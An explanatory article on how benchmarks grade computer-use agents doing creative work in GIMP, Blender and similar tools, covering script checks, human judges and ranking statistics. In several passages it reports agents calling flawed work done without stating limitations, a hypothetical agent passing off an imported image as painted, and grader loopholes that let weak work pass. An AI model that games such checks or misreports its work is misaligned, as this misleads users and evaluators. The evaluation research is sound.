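# Evaluating computer-use agents on open-ended creative software tasks without reference answers

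## Why is it hard to grade creative work that an agent makes in ordinary software?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary programs through their graphical interface. It receives screenshots and returns mouse clicks, drags and keystrokes. Researchers measure such agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Most office chores are easy to score because someone can write down the right result in advance and compare the agent's result with it. Creative work in GIMP (a free image editor), Blender (a 3D modelling program) or Premiere Pro (a video editor) usually has no such reference answer. Graders must instead rely on scripts that test a few properties of the result, on people, on other AI models, or on the record of what the agent did.

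### How a run proceeds

A run begins with a computer in a prepared state and a brief that tells the agent what to make. The agent gets a screenshot and picks an action, the computer carries out the action, and the agent gets a new screenshot. This repeats until the agent declares the task done, gives up, or runs out of steps.

*DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 538 desktop tasks that includes image, video, audio and 3D software, formally defines how an agent acts and is scored. At step *t*, the agent sees a screenshot *x_t* and chooses an action *a_t* from *A* ∪ {DONE, ASK, FAIL}, where *A* contains the clicks, keystrokes and scrolls, and ASK puts a question to the user. When the run stops at step *T*, a function *R* turns the final state of the desktop, *s_T*, into a score of 0 or 1. Earlier steps affect the score only through their effect on *s_T*.

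An agent's claim that it has finished is poor evidence that it did the task well. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) covers 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Among 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agents reported 349 as done without mentioning any limitation. So the grader has to inspect the end state, meaning the files and programs as the agent left them.

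*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known benchmark that works this way. Each task has its own evaluation script and its own starting state, set up to look like a person's half-finished work. A configuration file prepares the machine, the agent works, the surrounding software retrieves the relevant files, and the script tests them. In one task, quoted in a review of the benchmark by the research group Epoch AI, an image is already open in GIMP and the user wants the background layer filled with green and the object layer left alone. A script can check this by reading the colours of the two layers. Epoch AI points out that an agent is not penalised for reaching the target state through an unexpected series of actions.

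### What the scores cover

OSWorld launched in April 2024 with 369 tasks. People completed about 72% of them and the best agent completed 12.24%, according to the project page, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*. By August 2026 the top entry had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% using only the graphical interface. Most of that rise is probably real, but the benchmark also changed. Its developers revised most of the instructions and scripts in July 2025, and Epoch AI found that about another tenth of the instructions had changed since. The tasks are also short, with a median of six actions.

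XLANG Lab, the group at the University of Hong Kong behind OSWorld, responded to the high scores with a harder successor. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours and have an average of 27 checkpoints each. Epoch AI explains that the benchmark's completion rate counts only tasks in which every checkpoint passes, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints an agent satisfies per task. In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, compared with a score of 83.5% on the older benchmark.

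In early December 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked first on the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, completing 44.33% of tasks with a partial score of 77.67%. A second entry for the same model, with the same listed effort and tool setting, shows 31.43% of tasks completed, so small differences on the leaderboard may not mean much.

Newer models have higher scores on a different version, OSWorld 2.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, from November 2026, reports 89.3% for that model, 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 81.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. These are partial scores on the "offline set", the tasks that need no internet connection, so they are not comparable to the 44.33%. They are also not directly comparable to partial scores on version 2.0. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the offline set of 2.0, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, and 79.5% on that of 2.1, according to Anthropic's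 table.

Agents now do very well on tasks where a grader can state the right result. Three models score 98% on Artificial Analysis's office tasks, and the company gave up on making the tasks harder because it found no fair way to separate the best models. A typical check in these tasks is that cell C5 shows 200 and the other cells have not changed, but nobody can write a check like that for a painting.

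### Two lighthouses

Suppose the brief is "Paint a lighthouse at dusk in GIMP and export it as a PNG". One agent opens a blank canvas, adds a gradient for the sky, builds the tower from selections and brush strokes, adds a lamp, and exports the picture. Another agent takes a picture from an image generator, opens it in GIMP, and exports it. Both runs produce a PNG image of a lighthouse at dusk, and the second may well look better. A scoring function that checks only for the right kind of picture in the right format gives both runs a 1.

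Three separate things stand in the way of a reference answer here, and they call for different remedies.

One difficulty is that many different results are acceptable. In a painting of a lighthouse, the tower can stand on the left or the right, be striped or plain white, and be drawn in thick strokes or flat shapes. A pixel-by-pixel comparison with a stored painting would fail every agent that painted the lighthouse differently, and a comparison loose enough to accept all the good lighthouses would probably accept many bad ones.

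Benchmark builders mostly avoid this problem by excluding open-ended tasks. When the range of valid outputs has clear bounds, *OSWORLD 2.0* uses tolerant checks or has a model answer a yes-or-no checklist, such as whether an edited image meets visual requirements. When the range has no clear bounds, its developers tighten the instruction or drop the task. Model-based checks supply only 11.53% of the total score, and no task depends on them for more than half of its points. This is a reasonable way to build a dependable benchmark, but the scores provide little evidence about open-ended work, even though the benchmark includes a video editor (Shotcut), an audio workstation (REAPER) and a program for writing sheet music (MuseScore). *DeskCraft* covers more creative software but also scores it with fixed rules. A good result on these benchmarks shows that an agent can operate a creative program,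 but not whether it can make a good picture.

Creative work is also hard to grade because an agent can reach the same result in many ways. Even if everyone agreed on one ideal picture of a lighthouse, one agent could shade the sky with the gradient tool, another with a large soft brush, and a third with a script. A stored list of correct actions therefore cannot serve as the reference answer either. Less creative tasks also allow different methods. Epoch AI estimates that an agent can do about 15% of OSWorld's tasks with only a command line, and can replace much of the intended clicking with commands and Python scripts in another 30%.

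Scoring the end state is fair to all these routes, and a spreadsheet's owner usually wants this because the numbers are what matter. In the lighthouse task, however, it also accepts the work of the agent that opened a ready-made image. A grader can't tell from the PNG whether that was another valid route or a shortcut that meets the wording of the brief but avoids the work its author had in mind.

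The brief also leaves out details of what the user wants. It gives no size or style, and it doesn't specify whether the user wants to move the tower later, which would require separate layers, or whether "paint" means painting or just "get me a picture of". Wang and colleagues observe that people doing real desktop work rarely fix a complete specification at the start; they clarify, interrupt and revise as they see the work take shape. *DeskCraft* therefore has 152 tasks in which a simulated user sends further messages in answer to a question, after a set number of steps, or once the agent signals that it has finished. This makes the test more realistic, but Wang and colleagues still had to decide beforehand what the user would want.

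Even simple formatting instructions can be unclear in this way. One OSWorld task asks the agent to align a text box on a slide to the right, and Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether "align" clearly meant the text inside the box or could equally mean the box itself. They noticed that people who knew the conventions for slides, images or code better were less likely to find a task hopelessly ambiguous. Each OSWorld task had one intended reading, which people could often guess sensibly. Conventions help much less with a brief for a lighthouse, whose writer may not know what they want until they see it.

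A more detailed brief solves only part of the grading problem. Instructions such as "flat style, 1920 by 1080 pixels, keep the layers" remove some of the guesswork but still allow an enormous number of acceptable paintings. An instruction such as "use only GIMP's own drawing tools" limits how the agent can make the painting, but the grader then needs a way to check whether the agent complied.

### What a grader can look at

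The most obvious evidence is the finished work, here the PNG. The user asked for it, and any judgement of quality has to start with it, but it contains little reliable information about where the picture came from.

The agent may also leave a project file, the editable file behind the finished work. GIMP's own format keeps layers, masks and text as separate objects, while a PNG merges everything into one flat image. A project file can therefore show whether the tower is still a separate object that someone could move. However, it doesn't record individual brush strokes, and a picture painted on one layer produces a file that looks much like an imported picture. The lighthouse brief requires only a PNG, so there may be no project file. A grader who wants one has to request it in the brief or extract the same information from the running program.

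The trajectory is the full record of the run: screenshots, actions and any reasoning the agent wrote down. In the second lighthouse run, it would normally show the agent opening the ready-made image. It also helps diagnose failures. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Dong (2026) objects to grading by end state alone because it hides how and why agents fail, and an agent that makes typing errors needs a different fix from one that clicks in the wrong place. But trajectories can be long, and a human or automated grader has to read them. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task on *OSWORLD 2.0*, compared with about 30 on that benchmark's predecessor.

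Finally, a grader can collect people's preferences, for example by showing them both lighthouses and asking which they like better. For many creative tasks, this comes closest to what "good" means. But people who see only the pictures can't judge how they were made, so they may reasonably prefer the one that the agent did not paint.

### Wrong verdicts and agreement between graders

A grader can pass a failed run (a false positive) or fail a successful one (a false negative). Epoch AI found an OSWorld task whose script could produce a false positive. The user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big and asks to zoom out a little, but the script checks only that the zoom level went down, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% would pass. Scripts also produce false negatives. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 runs that five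 benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, some because of the evaluator and some because the task itself was broken.

For the lighthouse painting, a rule requiring five layers would fail a good painting made on a single layer, while a rule requiring only a PNG with some orange and dark blue would pass a smear.

Counting such errors requires knowing which runs really succeeded. For creative work that knowledge comes from human judgement, and people differ. Researchers therefore often report how far two graders agree, whether the two are people, models or one of each. The plain percentage of agreement flatters them, because two graders who flipped coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

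κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of cases in which the graders agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each grader passes a run. Suppose two graders judge 100 runs, agree on 80, and each pass half. Both would pass a run by chance with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and both would fail it with the same probability, so p_e = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Then κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

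The correction matters most when nearly all runs get the same verdict, which can easily happen on a benchmark where agents almost always succeed or almost always fail. If each grader passed 90 of the 100 runs and they still agreed on 80, the agreement expected by chance would be 82, and kappa would fall slightly below zero.

Kappa does not show which grader is right, or whether the disagreements are mostly false positives or false negatives. Two graders who look only at the exported PNG could agree perfectly and both pass the lighthouse, even though it was not painted in GIMP.

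## How much can a script check without a reference answer?

A script can grade creative work without a reference answer when the brief states properties that a program can read from the result. If the brief asks for a 1920 by 1080 image with a text layer called "Title", the script opens the project file, reads the size and looks for the layer. Any picture with those properties passes, whatever else it contains. A pass is therefore strong evidence that the agent did what the user wanted if the stated properties cover most of it, but very weak evidence if they cover only the file format.

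### Reading the project file

DeskCraft uses scripts to grade all 538 of its tasks, which run in 11 applications, including Blender and the video editor Kdenlive. Of these tasks, 386 are standard tasks with one fixed instruction, and the rest are interactive tasks with a simulated user. Wang and colleagues built functions that extract structured data from the project file or the running program and apply rules to the extracted fields. For example, a video project lists its tracks, clips and effects, so a rule can test whether a clip starts at the right second without anyone watching the video. The standard tasks use more than 300 such functions. Practitioners drafted a document on how to verify the tasks in each application, a language model then wrote the functions, and a person and a model reviewed them.

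For some tasks, the script compares the agent's file with a reference answer stored as a "gold file". This makes sense when the instruction allows only one right result.

The standard tasks come in three levels of difficulty. A level 1 task asks for one clearly specified operation, and a level 2 task combines two to four operations that depend on each other. A level 3 task asks for a complete deliverable, modelled on a real professional workflow and supplied with several resource files. These are the percentages of tasks that three of the 18 tested agents passed:

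| Agent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All standard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 41.7 | 41.0 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0 | 40.7 | 9.5 | 31.6 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 19.9 | 10.7 | 1.0 | 11.4 |

Kimi-K2.6 had the best score on the standard tasks, at 33.8%. Newer models have since overtaken both Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.4 and would probably score higher. The scores also depend a good deal on luck, since Kimi-K2.6 often passes a task in one run and fails it in another.

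For the two stronger agents, moving from one operation to several makes almost no difference, and the big drop comes at level 3. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to weak planning over long workflows. That is probably part of the explanation, but the scoring also contributes. An agent passes a task only if it meets every condition in the task's script, and the average number of conditions rises from 3.9 at level 1 to 7.7 at level 3. If an agent met each condition with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it would pass 0.8^3.9 ≈ 42% of tasks with 3.9 conditions and 0.8^7.7 ≈ 18% of tasks with 7.7, without being any worse at the individual steps. This is only an illustration, because real conditions are not independent and the mix of applications also differs between levels.

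The median instruction also gets longer, from 186 characters at level 1 to 501 at level 3. A script can fairly test only what the instruction specifies, so a long creative task needs a long list of requirements.

Kimi-K2.6 passed 67.6% of the standard Blender tasks, its highest pass rate in any program. This does not show that it is a good 3D artist.

Blender stores objects, materials and lights as named items with numeric settings, which probably makes it easy to write tasks whose results a script can read.

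### Scoring one drawing

Rules can also test the agent's actions. *DrawingBench* (Kim and Ryu, 2025) contains 250 prompts for a simple drawing program with a 1000 by 700 pixel canvas, six tools and eight colours. The models received a text description of the program and returned a list of mouse actions without seeing the canvas. Software then carried out the actions, and a script scored them against eight criteria.

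One of the prompts is "Draw a red circle in the center of the canvas". Kim and Ryu print an action list for a red circle, and a sample feedback message gives suitable rules: use the pen, use red, make at least one stroke, cover at least 30% of the canvas and stay in the centre. The action list selects the pen and red, then drags the pointer around an outline 100 pixels wide and 100 pixels high. With the weights from the paper's appendix, the scoring goes like this:

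| Criterion | Weight | The red circle |
|---|---|---|
| Required tools | 0.20 | Met: pen |
| Required colours | 0.20 | Met: red |
| Minimum strokes | 0.15 | Met: one |
| Minimum coverage | 0.10 | Missed |
| Position | 0.15 | Met: its middle is close to the canvas's |
| Size | 0.10 | The prompt sets none |
| Valid action format | 0.05 | Met |
| Valid coordinates | 0.05 | Met |

Coverage is the area of the smallest rectangle around the drawing, divided by the area of the canvas. Here that is (100 × 100) / (1000 × 700), or about 1.4%, far below 30%. If the script counts the unused size criterion as met, the circle scores 0.90. If it leaves that criterion out, the score is 0.80 / 0.90 ≈ 0.89.

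The paper's main text describes a different calculation. Its eight criteria include a maximum number of actions and placement in the corners instead of the two validity checks. The score is the plain share of criteria met, minus penalties for errors, plus a bonus for coverage and efficiency. The circle meets four of the five rules in the feedback message, which gives 0.80 before any bonus. Kim and Ryu call a score of 0.9 or more "perfect", so whether this circle qualifies depends on how the score is calculated.

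The agent could fix the problem by drawing a circle about 460 pixels across. But neither list of criteria tests for roundness, so a red scribble of the same size in the same place would score just as well. A diagonal line from corner to corner would have 100% coverage.

The four tested models, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged 0.925. After a round of feedback that named the rules they had missed, they averaged 0.954, and 92.8% of tasks reached 0.9. Every "hard" task reached 0.9, compared with 92.8% of the "medium" ones. Kim and Ryu attribute this to the hard prompts being clearer. Hard prompts, such as four squares in the four corners, contain an average of 4.2 explicit constraints, while medium prompts, such as a house, contain 2.8.

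Kim and Ryu's error analysis supports this explanation and also reveals a fault in the grading. When the prompt gave no size, models often lost coverage points because they drew a correct shape smaller than the script required. Kim and Ryu acknowledge that their rules cannot assess aesthetic quality and that people might prefer some drawings that break the rules.

### Writing checks for thousands of tasks

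Someone has to write all these checks, and each application stores its data differently. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write them, producing 32,112 tasks for training computer-use agents. Each task has a reward function, a script that turns the end state into a score between 0 and 1. Training reinforces whatever behaviour raises that score, including bad habits if the reward function is carelessly written.

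For each task, one AI agent, the Generator, prepares two virtual machines: one in the starting state and one with the task already done. A second agent, the Discriminator, writes the reward function. It reads the task and can inspect both machines, but it cannot see the Generator's setup scripts. Wang and colleagues separate the two jobs because a single agent tends to write a reward that re-checks its own setup steps instead of testing whether the task is complete. The Discriminator breaks the task into smaller criteria and combines them into one score. A third agent sends the work back for another round until, among other conditions, the reward function distinguishes the two machines.

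The finished machine is an example for testing the function, and later results don't have to match it. This helps with open-ended tasks, but one example is a weak test. If one machine has a blank GIMP canvas and the other has a painted lighthouse, a function that only checks for more than one colour would tell them apart. CUA-Gym therefore has a second filter. Several models vote on matters such as whether the instruction is clear and how easily an agent could cheat, and a strong agent attempts the task to show that it is solvable and that the reward tracks success.

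Training on 10,858 of these tasks raised a smaller Qwen3.5 model's score on OSWorld-Verified, the revised version of OSWorld, from 54.5% to 62.1%, and a larger model's from 62.2% to 72.6%. The rewards clearly carry useful information, but scripts also grade OSWorld-Verified, so the gains are not evidence that the rewards capture qualities that scripts miss.

Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, also generated their checks automatically, for 1,000 tasks in 33 applications. They give partial credit with a simple formula:

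R = (number of checks passed) / (number of checks)

A task has 6.9 checks on average. GPT-5.4 earned an average reward of 88.4% but fully completed only 68.3% of the tasks, so many of its failed attempts still earned much of the reward. The two measures can also rank models differently. Gemini 3 Flash completed more tasks than the small open model EvoCUA-8B (16.4% against 10.9%), but its average reward was slightly lower (37.0% against 38.1%).

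In one task, the agent has to arrange a short piano piece for piano quartet in MuseScore, with exact pitches for the viola and cello. Wei and colleagues list nine representative checks, including whether the score has exactly four parts, at least 52 notes, the right dynamics and exactly four staccato marks. Two of the nine, that the original file still exists and that the piece still has four measures in 4/4 time, are true before the agent does anything. On these nine checks alone, an agent that opened the file and gave up would earn 22% in partial credit. None of the nine tests the pitches, so an agent could enter 52 wrong notes and still get full marks on them. The complete script may be stricter. Still, counting notes is easy to script but a poor way to judge how the arrangement sounds.

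The OpenComputer pipeline proposes tasks without first considering whether a script can check them. On the project page, Wei and colleagues call this the most important rule for generating tasks, because otherwise the tasks would drift towards whatever is already easy to check. They still excluded 17 tasks from the benchmark because a script could not fully verify them. In the diagram editor Draw.io, for instance, a script can confirm that two boxes and an arrow exist, but it may not be able to confirm that the arrow visibly connects the boxes.

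This selection affects the most favourable evidence about scripts. The OpenComputer checks matched human annotators' verdicts on 113 of 120 runs, which is a good result for tasks that scripts can handle. But the annotators worked from the same kind of checklist, so the comparison shows that the script applies the list correctly without testing whether the list describes good work.

### The right kind of edit, in the right amount

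In the zoom task that Epoch AI criticised, the script accepted any lower zoom level, however tiny. Image editing has the same problem. For *GoldiBench*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) read the published checking code of several benchmarks and found that OSWorld's "increase" and "decrease" checks test only the direction of a change, so an agent asked to darken a photo slightly can pass by making it far too dark.

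A benchmark can avoid this by giving the exact value in the instruction, but people seldom make requests like that. In two online communities where people ask for photo edits, 99% and 100% of requests named no tool. The wording also affects how well agents do. On OSWorld's GIMP tasks, 94 published agents averaged 85% success on tasks about operating the interface and 39% on edits that named no tool.

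GoldiBench tests whether agents can judge the amount. It has 500 tasks in GIMP, Blender, the photo editors darktable and RawTherapee, and the vector editor Inkscape. Each task begins with a starting image and a hidden list of one to five editing steps with exact values. Applying those steps produces a target image. The evaluator reads the agent's settings from the project file, renders the image again and measures its distance from the target with CIEDE2000, a standard formula for how different two colours look. With ΔE for that distance, the score is:

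closeness = 1 − ΔE(result, target) / ΔE(start, target)

An exact match has a closeness of 1, doing nothing has a closeness of 0, and an edit that moves the image away from the target has a negative closeness. To pass, an agent needs a closeness of at least 0.75 and a remaining distance of at most 4. If the starting image is 10 units from the target, a result 2 units away has a closeness of 0.8 and passes. A result 5 units away fails, even though it has covered half the distance and looks like the right kind of edit.

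Yang and colleagues checked the measure by applying the hidden steps at different strengths. Edits within 10% of the correct strength nearly always passed, and edits at half or one and a half times the correct strength never did. They kept only tasks that behaved this way, which guaranteed much of this result. Human judgement gives weaker support, as the measure agreed with 72.5% of the 913 judgements made so far, all by one person. That person accepted only 80% of the results made with the exact hidden steps, so some of the disagreement comes from uncertainty about "the right amount", even with the target in view.

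The same agents get very different results depending on what they are told:

| Information given | Best result, writing a list of settings | Best result, using the interface |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and exact values | 100% | 98.8% |
| Target image and tools | 19.0% | 32.7% |
| Target image only | 13.4% | 17.8% |

GPT-6.1 Sol did best in the lower two rows, and Claude Opus 5.5 was best at operating the interface with exact values. Not knowing the tools explains little of the drop, because giving the agents the full manual did not help. When GPT-6.1 Sol received measurements of the difference between the starting image and the target, its pass rate with the tools given rose from 17% to 47% on a subset of tasks. The agents also failed to check their work. GPT-6.1 Sol could render its edit up to four times, but it always stopped after the first. When it had to use all four renders, it passed 50%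 of the tasks instead of 19%.

A benchmark that checks only the tool and the direction of the change would have missed most of this. GoldiBench can check the amount only because it compares the result with a reference answer, in this case an image. An image is more flexible than a stored list of actions, since any permitted combination of settings passes if the result is close enough. But someone must still choose the desired look beforehand. A user who wants a photo to feel "warm and cosy" has no target image, and many different edits could satisfy them.

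### How often scripts get the verdict wrong

Even a well-chosen rule can fail because of a bug. In one OpenComputer task, the agent had to import three photos into darktable, tag them and give them star ratings. It did everything correctly, but the script marked four of the ten criteria as failed because it looked for the tags in a database file where darktable no longer stored them. Wei and colleagues searched for such errors by comparing the scripts' verdicts with a model's on 450 simple runs. They traced disagreements in 76 runs to the checks and fixed 68 of these cases. The scripts' agreement with human annotators rose from 85.2% to 94.1%.

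In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Zihan Dong and colleagues audited 150 recorded failures from benchmarks already in use and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had succeeded but the grader rejected its work. The other 4.7% were on broken tasks that no agent could have passed, such as an OSWorld task that asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information.

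Of the 150 runs, 57 came from OSWorld-Verified. Eight of these (14%) were false negatives, in which the script did not recognise a valid alternative solution, and two more were broken tasks. If the same share of an agent's recorded failures were really successes, a reported score of 60% would correspond to a true score of about 66%, ignoring false positives. The sample is small, so the rate is uncertain. The reviewers also found the runs difficult to judge. Two human groups and two models all reviewed 104 of the runs, and their individual estimates of the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%.

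The audit sampled only failures, so it provides no estimate of how often scripts pass bad work (false positives). It also included no benchmark devoted to creative software, where both false positives and false negatives could well be more common. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Reward Modeling* that hand-written checks cannot accurately assess tasks that are open-ended or have several valid solutions, and a creative brief is usually both. False positives are the greater worry when the brief is loose, because the script has few properties to test and therefore few ways to catch bad work.

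### What a script can certify about the lighthouse

For the task "Paint a lighthouse at dusk in GIMP and export it as a PNG", a script can confirm that a new PNG exists, opens and is not blank. It can also measure whether the upper part of the image runs from orange to dark blue, but this is not a reliable test for dusk, because a good painting might have a purple sky.

A script can check more when the brief is more detailed. If the user asks for the GIMP project file with the tower on its own layer, the script can find a layer called "tower" and confirm that it contains pixels, but the layer list doesn't show whether those pixels look like a tower. If the user also specifies the tower's height, position and colours, a script can check each of them. But then the user has made most of the creative decisions, and the task mainly tests whether the agent can follow a plan.

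A script can also check only part of how the agent made the picture. GoldiBench rejects results that contain imported pixels, and it can recover adjustments such as exposure and colour balance because the project file stores their settings. Ordinary brush strokes leave no such settings. A script could search the action log for the brush tool, as DrawingBench does, but an agent could pass that check with a stroke that leaves no visible mark.

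A script can compare the painting with the numbers, names and colours stated in the brief, but it can't establish whether the lighthouse is any good, because the brief gives no measurable standard for a convincing sky or a pleasing composition.

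## What do human judges add, and how reliable are they?

Unlike a script, a person needs no measurable standard to decide whether a painted sky is convincing. But two people may disagree about the same sky. How often this happens depends on the judges, how similar the works are, and the question asked. Researchers usually ask which of two works is better, whether a client would accept a work, or how good it is on a numerical scale.

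### Choosing between two agents

Computer Agent Arena is a website where people compare computer-use agents on tasks of their own (Wang, Wang and colleagues, *Computer Agent Arena*, 2026). The user picks Windows or Ubuntu, sets up the desktop (by uploading a file, for instance) and writes a brief. Two anonymous agents then work on the brief at the same time in identical virtual machines. The site records both runs and replays them side by side, marking where each agent clicked or typed. The user picks the better agent or declares a tie, and separately labels each run as correct, partially correct or wrong. The site reveals which agents took part only after the user has judged them.

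Wang and colleagues collected 3,418 votes and kept 2,201 after removing duplicates, off-topic requests, broken sessions and the weakest models. The site had 1,058 users, 821 of them paid participants from the crowdsourcing service Prolific. The 12 agents date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Claude Sonnet 4 came first, and users labelled 52.0% of its runs correct.

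Correctness mattered most to the voters. When both runs were correct, neither the number of steps nor the speed had a consistent effect on the vote. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than agents that asked none or many. This is a correlation, and better agents may be better at knowing when to ask. Wang and colleagues also examined 100 selected cases and found that users sometimes, especially in open-ended tasks, preferred an agent that had failed but had understood the request, made some progress or tried to fix its mistakes.

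Results from the arena differ noticeably from those of scripted benchmarks. CoAct-1, an agent that combines clicking with writing code, completed 60.1% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, but users labelled only 41.8% of its arena runs correct. This is probably partly because the users' briefs were vaguer, averaging about 17 words, and often had no single right result.

To find out whether other people would have voted the same way, Wang and colleagues had three annotators independently label 100 of the recorded runs. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (similar to Cohen's kappa, but works for more than two annotators), was 0.72 for preference and 0.78 for correctness.

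That is fairly good agreement, but few of the tasks were artistic, and agreement about paintings could easily be lower. "Content creation" made up 31.1% of the tasks, but this category includes spreadsheets, slides and documents as well as image editing. GIMP accounted for 2.9% of the desktop setups that users chose, and Windows Paint for 2.6%.

### Turning votes into a ranking

Each vote compares only two agents, and some pairs may meet rarely. The Bradley–Terry model combines all the votes into one ranking. It gives each agent a strength β and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on their two strengths:

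P(A beats B) = e^β_A / (e^β_A + e^β_B)

Rearranging this gives a simpler form, in which P is the chance that A wins:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β_A − β_B

If A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, the gap in strength is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41. Most leaderboards convert strengths to the Elo scale used in chess. Computer Agent Arena uses the formula Elo = 400 × log10(e^β) + 1000, so the same gap is 400 × log10(1.5) ≈ 70 points. Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, and the 1000 is an arbitrary starting point.

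A program fits the model by searching for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The fitted model also predicts results for pairs that were never compared. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so A should beat C about 69% of the time. In the arena's table, Claude Sonnet 4 has 1167 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet has 1140, so Claude Sonnet 4 should win only 54% of the time. It should beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is last with 829 points, about 87% of the time.

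With few votes, these numbers are very uncertain. If A wins 60 of 100 comparisons, a 95% confidence interval for its true win rate runs from about 50% to 70%, which corresponds to an Elo lead of 3 to 144 points. Wang and colleagues therefore recalculated the ranking on 1,000 random resamples of the votes and ordered the agents by the lower end of their intervals. They also tested the ranking by randomly altering some votes. The correlation between the new and original order (Kendall's tau) was 0.87 with 10% of votes altered and 0.61 with 30%.

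About a third of the votes were ties, and the arena counts a tie as half a win for each agent, whether the user thought the runs were equally good or both bad. The ranking therefore cannot show whether even the top agent is good enough, which is why the separate correctness labels are useful. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) presents a similar platform where judges can also reject both results or abstain. It points to older extensions of the Bradley–Terry model that estimate how likely ties are instead of splitting the win.

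A more basic problem is that the model assumes transitive preferences: if people prefer A to B and B to C, they should prefer A to C. The votes of a group can violate this even if every voter is consistent. Suppose there are three lighthouse paintings, one detailed, one colourful and one calm, and three equally large groups of voters:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
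| Group 1 | Detailed | Colourful | Calm |
| Group 2 | Colourful | Calm | Detailed |
| Group 3 | Calm | Detailed | Colourful |

Voters prefer the detailed painting to the colourful one, the colourful one to the calm one, and the calm one to the detailed one, each by two to one. If voters see every pair equally often, the model gives all three paintings the same strength and predicts a 50% win rate for each pair, although one painting in each pair actually wins 67% of the time. Its predictions are worse if voters never compare the calm painting with the detailed one. The model then places the detailed painting about 240 Elo points above the calm one and predicts that it would win 80% of their comparisons, when it would actually win 33%.

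The same thing could happen with agents that have different styles. Wang and colleagues observed that some agents reliably beat certain opponents but struggled against others, and that the order of the agents changed with the type of task. Some of these patterns may be due to chance, since several pairs had few votes. But a ranking of creative agents should still include a comparison of predicted and recorded win rates for each pair, because narrow confidence intervals do not show that a single scale fits the votes.

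### Would a client accept the work?

People who commission creative work mostly want to know whether it is good enough. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around this question. It contains 240 freelance projects in fields including 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design, video and audio. Each project has a brief, input files and a professional's finished work. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project.

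The professional's work sets the standard, but the agent doesn't have to reproduce it. An agent making an animated advertisement, for example, can choose different characters and colours. Judges read the brief, open both versions and give the agent's work one of three grades. The lowest grade means a reasonable client would reject the work, the middle grade means it is acceptable and as good as the professional's, and the top grade means it is better. Three people judge each project, and the majority decides. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that receive one of the top two grades.

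Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that some work, especially design, could satisfy it and still fall short of professional standards. A checklist has this weakness whether a script or a person applies it. The researchers also tell judges to think as a reasonable client would, to keep personal taste out of the verdict.

Judges agreed on 94.4% of the acceptance verdicts, but much of that agreement could be due to chance, because agents failed nearly every project when the benchmark came out. The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Two judges who each accepted a random 5% of projects would agree on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% of them. At those rates, 94.4% agreement would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.4.

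Judges also compared pairs of AI-made works and said which was better or whether they were equal. They agreed only 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for random answers. They chose opposite winners in just 5.9% of cases, and in the remaining 37% one judge picked a winner while the other called the works equal. So the direction of a preference seems quite reliable, but judges differ in how large a difference must be before they call one work better.

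Scores have risen a lot since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page has the same three models at the top. Newer models would probably do better. The agents had a Linux desktop with programs such as Blender, GIMP and Kdenlive, but they could also write code, so these scores measure the quality of the finished work more than skill with a graphical interface.

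Trained human judges can notice faults that nobody would think to write a script for in advance. In one project, the client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Claude Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier AI versions, but the Center for AI Safety still considered it unprofessional because the prongs holding the stone were crude.

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) relies on professionals in a similar way. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and involve documents, slides, photos, video, audio and design files. Experts from the relevant occupation read the request and rank unlabelled results, including one by a human professional. The best model in the paper, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons, but far stronger models have since replaced all those tested.

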